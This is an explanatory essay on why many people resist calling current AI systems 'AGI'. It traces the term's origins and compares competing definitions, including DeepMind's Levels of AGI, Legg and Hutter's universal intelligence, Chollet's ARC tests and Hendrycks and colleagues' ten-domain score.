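# Why the public resists the term AGI: images of a superhuman, infallible machine and narrower notions of general capability

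## The term AGI and the claim that the public resists it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with broad ability across many kinds of task. Researchers have never agreed on how broad or how good that ability has to be, but several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, that AGI was here, and neither defined the term.

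Many people still won't call any existing system AGI. The title of Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay from the same month, translates roughly as "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?" One explanation is that researchers use the term to mean a machine about as capable as a person, while most listeners picture the flawless machine minds in films, see a chatbot make mistakes, and conclude that AGI must be a long way off. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what today's systems are and partly on what the people who coined the term wanted from it.

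### Narrow AI, language models and agents

Narrow AI can do only one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that pocket calculators are both superhuman and narrow, so how many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from people confusing the two.

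A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Although next-word prediction looks like a narrow task too, a program has to pick up grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this made even the first LLMs general, though they were barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, on the similar grounds that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In people, language and reasoning can be separate, since someone with brain damage may lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean division.

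An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. Given a programming job, it may search the web, write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Most current agents combine an LLM with software that lets it operate a computer. Huxiu gives an example from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who had early access to GPT-6 Astra. The model built him a web version of the Library of Alexandria as it stood around 250 BC, which visitors can walk through, with readable scrolls and rival historical accounts of the library's decline. That took programming, historical research and design, which different people usually do. The model also fails often. It can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent.

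### Where the term came from

The ambition behind AGI is much older than the term. John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, explains that McCarthy wanted to set his own interest in reasoning and logic apart from cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. But the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers the name a marketing term from its first use, one that grouped a mixed set of problems under a label that would appeal to a funder.

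The workshop proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes two early statements of how far this might go. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted machines whose range of problems would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied." In 1965 I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. The difference between matching people and surpassing them still matters. Both ideas appeared decades before anyone spoke of AGI, although Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* places the term's coinage in the mid-20th century.

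Progress came far more slowly than the founders had promised. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, and confidence collapsed again in the late 1980s; people in the field call these slumps AI winters. Researchers moved to smaller problems on which they could show results. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a drawback of this shift, which is that the intelligence now came largely from the programmer, who worked out how to solve one problem and wrote the solution down. Talking about more ambitious goals became embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalled to Musser that if you spoke of building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase."

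The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside that circle. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-copying factories, especially if machines ran them, would let rival powers build huge arsenals very quickly and tempt each of them to strike first. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that such a machine would stay level with people for long. It would not tire, and its makers could copy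 it without twenty years of schooling, so "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability."

The phrase did not catch on, and a second group arrived at it independently. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about attempts at powerful AI "at the human level and beyond". Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because a chess program is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but preferred it to the other options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that everyone else's work was "weak". John Searle had also already used it in philosophy for a thesis about whether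 a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel conceded that the word was awkward, because no real system will ever be totally general. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives one account of why this group wanted the term in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says researchers who saw their colleagues working on single tasks such as chess wanted to return to the original goal. In *Artificial general intelligence*, the book that came out of this effort, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had no name and aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. Goertzel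 admitted to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that one main aim was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. There Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had private AGI ambitions and kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and one has been held every year since.

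The term soon spread beyond this small community. Legg went on to found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and he is now chief AGI scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's founders first used other terms. Their 2015 launch announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*, called existing systems "narrow" and held out the prospect of "human-level AI". By the time the company wrote its Charter, its mission was AGI, which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever repeated nearly the same definition when they announced a new legal structure that would let the company raise more capital, and they traced the mission back to the Dartmouth conjecture. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI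 and beyond* defines AGI more briefly as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans."

The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, writes in *The AGI Mythology* that companies such as OpenAI took over the term in the 2010s, using it first as shorthand for a machine that would rival and eventually surpass people, and later as a marketing device.

### Four premises

The explanation that blames the word can sound like a single observation. It is four, and all of them have to hold:

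1. As researchers use it, the term asks only for broad ability at about a person's level.
2. Popular images present a machine mind as superhuman and infallible.
3. The public takes "AGI" in that sense.
4. People refuse the word because they see present systems err, and not for some other reason.

The history shows why none of these premises can be assumed, so the following sections examine each one separately.

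*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* defines AGI modestly, as a system with the general cognitive abilities typical of humans. Other definitions go further. Gubrud wrote of systems that "rival or surpass" the human brain, Goertzel's book was to cover the human level "and beyond", and OpenAI's definitions require a system to outperform people. If specialists often define AGI as exceeding human ability, members of the public who expect the same have not misunderstood them.

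Premise 2 combines two properties, superhuman ability and infallibility, but a machine can have either one alone. A superhuman machine may still make mistakes, just as the best chess player in the world loses games, and an infallible machine may be trivial, like a calculator that never gets a sum wrong. Films and novels may well depict one property without the other. The explanation needs infallibility in particular, because ordinary errors would count against a machine thought to be infallible but hardly against one thought to be brilliant.

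Bender argues that when scientists speak earnestly of thinking machines, they draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction, from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", to Isaac Asimov's stories. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence, a machine far beyond the best humans, or something with a soul or consciousness. Official language has not helped. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that Tewari opposes. These are informed impressions of what people hear, and only asking people can show whether the impressions are right. If a large share of people have consciousness in mind, their picture differs from the one in premise 2.

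The last premise is the hardest to establish because it is about causes. Somebody could hold the cinematic picture of AGI and still reject the label for an unrelated reason, such as distrust of the company selling the product. Specialists who withhold the word do so for varied reasons, some of which have nothing to do with wrong answers. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Goertzel finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

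### Three kinds of resistance

"The public resists the term" can also describe three quite different situations, and the explanation runs them together.

Some people do not know the term AGI, and may have no view on it even if they use a chatbot every day. That is enough to explain why they never apply the term, without assuming that they imagine a perfect machine.

Others know the term but deny that it fits a given system. Bach and Goertzel do this, as does someone who says that a program that invents a court case cannot be generally intelligent. The explanation is meant for people like this last one. According to it, they require infallibility and would accept the label if they learned how modest the researchers' standard is.

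A third group objects to the word itself, however well the machine performs. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities interfere with each other. She thinks AGI is a very good marketing slogan. In the same article Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term spread, remembers it as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games. The position paper *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects the concept as a goal for the field. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also avoids the term as too much like science fiction and prefers "powerful AI".

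People may answer "no" to the question "Does AGI exist yet?" for different reasons. One respondent may never have heard of AGI and be guessing, another may have seen a chatbot get a sum wrong, and a third may think the concept is confused. A survey that asks only this question cannot distinguish between them, and a clearer definition would change the mind of at most one of them.

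## How researchers define AGI: breadth of ability and level of ability

Some researchers use "AGI" to mean only a machine with broad ability at about a person's level. Others set the level well above an ordinary person's, and a few define it by other measures, such as how quickly a system learns or how much paid work it could do.

A single scale of intelligence can't sensibly rank a system whose breadth and level of ability are very different. A pocket calculator does arithmetic at a very high level but can do almost nothing else, while a chatbot from 2023 would attempt almost any question but did most things worse than someone with the relevant training.

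### Levels of AGI

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that is better known as "Levels of AGI", classifies AI systems on a grid with one axis for breadth and one for level. Breadth, which it calls "generality", is either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level, which it calls "performance", has six steps. From Level 2 upwards, a system has to do at least as well as a given share of the adults who have the skill being tested. For written English, for instance, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

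| Level | Standard | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | online services that farm out small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
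| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | the chess program Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0 because they grade only AI, and a calculator contains none. Judged by its results alone, it would be at the top of the narrow column. Chess programs rank near the top of that column, with Deep Blue at Level 4 and Stockfish at Level 5. The chatbots of 2023 are in the general column at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". They wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2, but a system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, and they were still at Level 1 in mathematics and factual accuracy.

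The grid is for machines, but an average adult can be roughly placed on it. On things nearly every adult can do, such as following a conversation, the average adult is at about the 50th percentile more or less by definition and so reaches Level 2, "Competent". On programming or reading X-rays, the comparison group is programmers and radiologists, and the average adult falls far short. Whether an ordinary person would count as Competent overall therefore depends on how many specialist tasks are on the list, and Morris and colleagues don't supply a list. They do say that Level 2 best matches most existing definitions of AGI, including Legg's, though most people may not reach it.

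*Levels of AGI* also places other people's definitions on its grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, required only Level 1. OpenAI's definition corresponds to Level 4, matching the top one percent of skilled adults. So the first premise is roughly true of Legg's definition but clearly false of OpenAI's.

The grid does not measure how a system achieves its results, and Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill and consciousness. They also want to rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it into use, which is difficult. They placed DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because it drew better pictures than most people can, although it often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. In practice, they add, it may have been only at Level 2, because most users couldn't write prompts good enough to get the best results.

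Breadth is the weaker of the two axes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the original grid classes every system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They propose five grades of generality instead. A program that played every board game, translated forty languages and did nothing else would be hard to classify on the original grid. Morris and colleagues also decline to say what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are generally intelligent despite their uneven abilities.

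### Universal intelligence

A much older definition does without people altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a chess computer or a machine unlike anything that exists. They went through dozens of earlier definitions and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the phrase into a formula:

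Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that receives signals and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
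- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Two games adapted from Legg and Hutter's paper show how the sum works. In both, the prizes halve each round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), so they total at most 1. In the button game, the player presses "up" or "down", and every press after the first wins a prize if it differs from the press before. In the coin game, the player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show. One head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best plan is always to guess one. Nobody can compute K exactly, but if we arbitrarily say that the button game takes 3 bits to describe and the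 coin game 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

| Player | Button game | Coin game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same choice, and guesses one head | 0 | 1/2 | 0 + 1/64 = 0.016 |
| Chooses at random | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/16 + 1/96 = 0.073 |
| Plays both games perfectly | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 + 1/64 = 0.141 |

The player who always makes the same choice plays the coin game as well as possible but still comes last. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue. Chess is a complicated environment, so their measure gives it little weight. Because Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments, they rank it below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

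The ranking depends on these arbitrary values, though. If the button game takes 5 bits and the coin game 3, the repetitive player scores 0.063 and overtakes the random one, at 0.057. The real K has a milder version of this problem, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

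They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a polynomial that fits the four numbers perfectly gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will on average do best where simple environments count for most. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

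Universal intelligence deliberately ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their scale also has no mark for "human-level". AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent that no computer could run, is at the top.

Humans are the hardest case for this definition. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing what the senses deliver, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person might score no better than some existing learning algorithms. That would be odd, since humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence. Nobody can simply run the test to find out, because a computer can only approximate the true score. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes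 it hard to build a practical test from the formula.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to look at. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a given task, and the result says little about how the system would cope with a new one. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

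(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system had before learning. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning, so repeating a lesson it has already absorbed doesn't count. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the finished solution has to depart from the simplest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If that program also works on the new cases, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit for solving them. Chollet then multiplies by the value we place on the task, allows for the chance that learning fails, and averages over all the tasks in a chosen range. Like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either.

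This leads Chollet to think there is some justice in the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. AI researchers usually complain that this is moving the goalposts. But nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for many other things. A chess program got its skill from its programmers, and the intelligence it displays is theirs. If he is right, someone can watch a machine do something brilliant and deny that it is generally intelligent without misunderstanding the term.

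Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about human intelligence. He argues that it is specialised and that we only know how to assess the range of tasks that matter to humans. He therefore considers it necessary to measure machines against people, and pointless to look for one absolute scale.

François Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school learning, only what psychologists believe people have from very early in life, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. This is meant to prevent a system from relying on what it has memorised.

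ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the tests are meant to measure the gap between current AI and that standard. They therefore consist of tasks that ordinary people can do and machines can't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved every puzzle in the second edition without training, while the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24 percent.

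Each time AI systems close the gap, the organisers need a new test. Reasoning models came close to full marks on the first edition. In the third, which consists of small games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on nearly every level. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. That is reasonable, but it leaves a definition of AGI with no test that could show a system has met it. There is also some doubt about what a high score means. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the first edition to examine whether systems that get the right answer have learned the rule well enough to reuse it in closely related puzzles.

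Learning efficiency leaves out most of what makes a machine useful. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read, and the formula for learning efficiency divides the model's skill by the amount of that text relevant to the task. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do their job has no reason to care how much text it was trained on.

### A well-educated adult

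Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) come closest to the modest meaning of AGI in *A Definition of AGI*. They require an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", their terms for breadth and level. They explicitly do not require it to have the combined knowledge of all educated adults.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology to make this measurable. The theory draws on a century of statistical work on ability tests and divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones within them. The researchers derive ten domains from it and give each one 10 points out of 100. They then set tasks for every domain, many adapted from tests for people, and score two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

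| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems that habit won't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
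| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling quickly and without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals suggest that AI was about a quarter of the way to matching a person in 2023 and more than halfway in 2025. But neither model could store anything new in the long term, so neither could recall last week's conversation unless someone supplied the text again. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system with 90 points and none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores, not just the total. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. GPT-5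 would drop to about 32 if memory storage counted for half of the total, and rise to 63 if it didn't count.

They also warn that a strength in one domain can hide a weakness in another. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model take in huge amounts of text at once, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. The result looks like general ability to users but fails on work that takes days or weeks.

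Inventing facts is the fault the public has heard most about, and avoiding it is worth 4 points out of 100 in the scoring. Both models scored zero on it. A model with full marks on everything else would score 96 while still making things up, which might be one reason people refuse the word AGI.

The comparison with a person is stricter than it sounds, because a score of 100 requires mastery of every item in all ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from simply having a college degree. Many graduates would lose points in calculus, and a deaf professor would lose most of the 10 points for auditory processing without lacking general intelligence. The scale also doesn't measure ability beyond the maximum score in each domain. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved new theorems would score no higher. The definition also excludes physical skills and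 specialist professional knowledge, and its examples are all in English.

A forum post, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues offers a test to run on a candidate, not a definition. Legg and Hutter anticipated this problem and compared intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If they had defined it as any sequence that passes a particular list of checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and because they advise testers to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. Without fixed questions, however, different graders may arrive at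 different scores.

### Economic value and automated research

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the jobs a system can do rather than by the make-up of its mind. Morris and colleagues see merit in this definition because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside and because money can be measured. Their main criticism is that some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, have no clear price.

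A system might be capable of most jobs but do none of them, because the law forbids it or customers don't want it. If AGI means that machines have actually taken over the work, this system doesn't qualify, but a change in the law could make it AGI without any change to the program. Morris and colleagues would judge the system by what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and separate economic value from general intelligence, since a narrow technology can be very valuable. Their example is the iPhone, which has earned billions but is not generally intelligent.

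The Charter sets the level above that of people, but some definitions are more demanding. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists one that reserves the term for an AI better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and that two people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

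Other definitions start from AI's effect on research. One is for "powerful AI", the term Amodei prefers. Another is for Recursive AI, a category Hendrycks and colleagues list alongside AGI. They define it as an AI that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development and produce markedly more advanced systems, all without human input. They single it out because each generation could then build the next, possibly all the way to superintelligence.

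Recursive AI is defined by one kind of work, designing and training AI models, which leaves out nearly everything that the ten domains cover. Hendrycks and colleagues say recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. A system might be superb at that work and change the world, yet not be general because it is useless at other tasks, such as following a film. Another might match a well-educated adult in everything and still be no help in an AI laboratory, since most well-educated adults would be no help there either. People who mean recursive AI when they say "AGI" are waiting for something that the modest definition doesn't describe.

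### Whether any definition could settle the matter

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the phrase "essentially contested concepts" for terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers never stop disagreeing over. Such a term both describes and praises, so no amount of evidence can settle whether it applies, even when the speakers aren't confused. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI is much like this, because to call something intelligent is to praise it, the concept has many parts, new cases keep changing it, and the rival parties know the term is disputed and use the dispute to their advantage.

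Aguilera Briones illustrates the problem by applying several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim would hold under a definition based purely on performance, but not under definitions like those of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without figures on how much labour the systems had replaced. People could agree on what the systems did and still disagree on whether they were AGI, because the definitions measure different quantities. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding, but readers can easily check the main result against the definitions.

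Even definitions of AGI that aim to be neutral involve value judgments. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes "Levels of AGI" among the "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which set out only to provide a common language for measuring progress. But Morris and colleagues want the tests to consist of tasks that people value, so somebody has to decide whose values count and which tasks to include.

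One reply to the contested-concept argument is that AGI may not fit Gallie's description. He also required that the disputing parties accept a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Hendrycks and colleagues would say that humans are that example, since they are the only general intelligence we know of. But this doesn't help much, because Chollet also takes humans as the model, and he looks at how they learn while Hendrycks and colleagues look at what they can do.

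As evidence that the disagreement over intelligence is shallower than it seems, Legg and Hutter cite a statement signed by 52 experts and the fact that standard IQ tests, when used properly, all measure approximately the same thing. Chollet notes that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define intelligence in 1986, their answers all diverged somewhat. People can agree on how to measure something in humans without agreeing on what it is. But the agreement on measurement is of little use for machines, because the abilities that IQ tests sample tend to go together in people, whereas GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

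The most convincing reply is that a definition can be useful without being the only correct one. Chollet offers his as one of many possible definitions, meant to guide research, and Morris and colleagues designed their grid to accommodate rival conceptions. Aguilera Briones accepts this and asks only that those who choose a definition for public use say who wrote it, who profits from it and who may change it. People can therefore decide what AGI means for a given purpose, but they can't expect everyone else to use the term the same way.

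Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition for two reasons. First, people differ enormously in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks, way to combine the results, or limit on time or resources. Second, even if everyone agreed on one representative human, that person would not be general, because humans fail at long sums that are trivial for a machine and do well mainly at what their surroundings have prepared them for. Majumdar concludes that AGI only makes sense relative to a stated set of tasks, a stated mix of them, a measure of success, and a limit on time and resources. Even a slight change in the mix may mean that a system no longer qualifies.

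Researchers who compare machines with people answer the first point by specifying which people they mean. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the third edition of its test and took the median number of moves, excluding players who gave up on the level. Each baseline is clear enough to use, but they differ, so a machine could beat one and fall short of another.

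Chollet had already agreed in 2019 that people are specialised. He still thinks the comparison with people has value, because any measure of intelligence has to fix a range of tasks, and the human range is the one we care about. Majumdar would probably accept this, as long as the claim is about ability within that range and not about generality as such.

Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide whether every possible system is or isn't an AGI. The proof rests on an old result in computer science about the limits of what programs can determine about other programs. It rules out a perfect test, but a perfect test isn't necessary. Morris and colleagues propose that if a system passes the great majority of a broad and growing set of tasks, including new ones that the testers invent, its remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice. Employers use similar reasoning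 when they hire someone after two interviews and a trial week.

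## Whether AGI must be perfect, superhuman or conscious

Researchers' definitions of AGI vary widely, but none requires a machine that is never wrong. People who won't call a system AGI may still require it to be infallible, or they may want it to know everything, outdo every human, or have experiences of its own.

A machine could be superhuman, infallible or conscious without having the other two properties. Someone who had memorised every book ever written would have a superhuman memory but could still make a mistake adding up a restaurant bill. A mouse presumably feels hunger and pain, though it is far less intelligent than a human.

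People are the usual example of general intelligence, and no person is infallible, all-knowing or better than everyone else at everything. If people have general intelligence, it can't require any of those traits. But people are conscious, so their example doesn't show whether general intelligence requires consciousness.

### Superintelligence and consciousness

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or consciousness, but he did not mention infallibility. That is one researcher's impression, but the AGI pioneers did help to blur the distinction between general and superhuman ability. They fully expected AGI to become superintelligence, because they saw no reason for progress to stop at human ability. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. People who associate the term with superhuman ability are therefore repeating what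 its inventors expected to happen, even if not all of them meant it by the word.

In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that a system can be general without being perfect. They admitted that the chatbots of the day invented scholarly citations and court cases and got simple sums wrong. Removing every flaw, including those people share, would in their view take a superintelligence, which was "a whole other project". They judged AGI by its range. The models could discuss nearly any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They could also pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the user's prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was built in 1945 and was far slower and less reliable than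 later computers.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also listed four reasons why most commentators would not call the models AGI: healthy doubt about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a wish to keep something special for human beings, and worry about the economic consequences. The list does not include an expectation of flawless machines. They were mostly describing specialists and critics, so the list is weak evidence about the wider public, but it does show that the term can meet plenty of resistance from people who don't have a perfect machine in mind.

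They advised keeping consciousness out of the definition. Nobody knows how to measure it, and asking the machine doesn't help, because its developers can train it to answer either way. OpenAI had in fact trained ChatGPT to say that it was not conscious. Learning that a system was conscious also would not change its score on any test of ability. These are good reasons to leave consciousness out of a definition meant for measurement, but neither this argument nor a more accurate chatbot will persuade someone who thinks a mind requires experience.

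About a week later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims for LLMs, rejected the essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). The same dispute resumed in February 2026, with better models and more careful arguments.

### The argument that language models already qualify

That month *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They concluded that current LLMs already are AGI by reasonable standards, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote a reply, the longer version of which is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

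Chen and his co-authors assume that humans have general intelligence, setting aside Gopnik's view that there is no such thing. They argue that we don't expect a person with general intelligence to be perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own subjects, or to master everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. Nor must a mind work the way a human brain does, or surpass human beings. Chen told Johnson that it is "a common misconception that AGI must be perfect", and that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. He concludes that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current LLMs.

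The term itself may be part of the trouble. The blog post *Turing cycles* points out that people adopted "AGI" to mark something beyond ordinary AI, and so they often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and his co-authors distinguish the two, but their readers already associate them.

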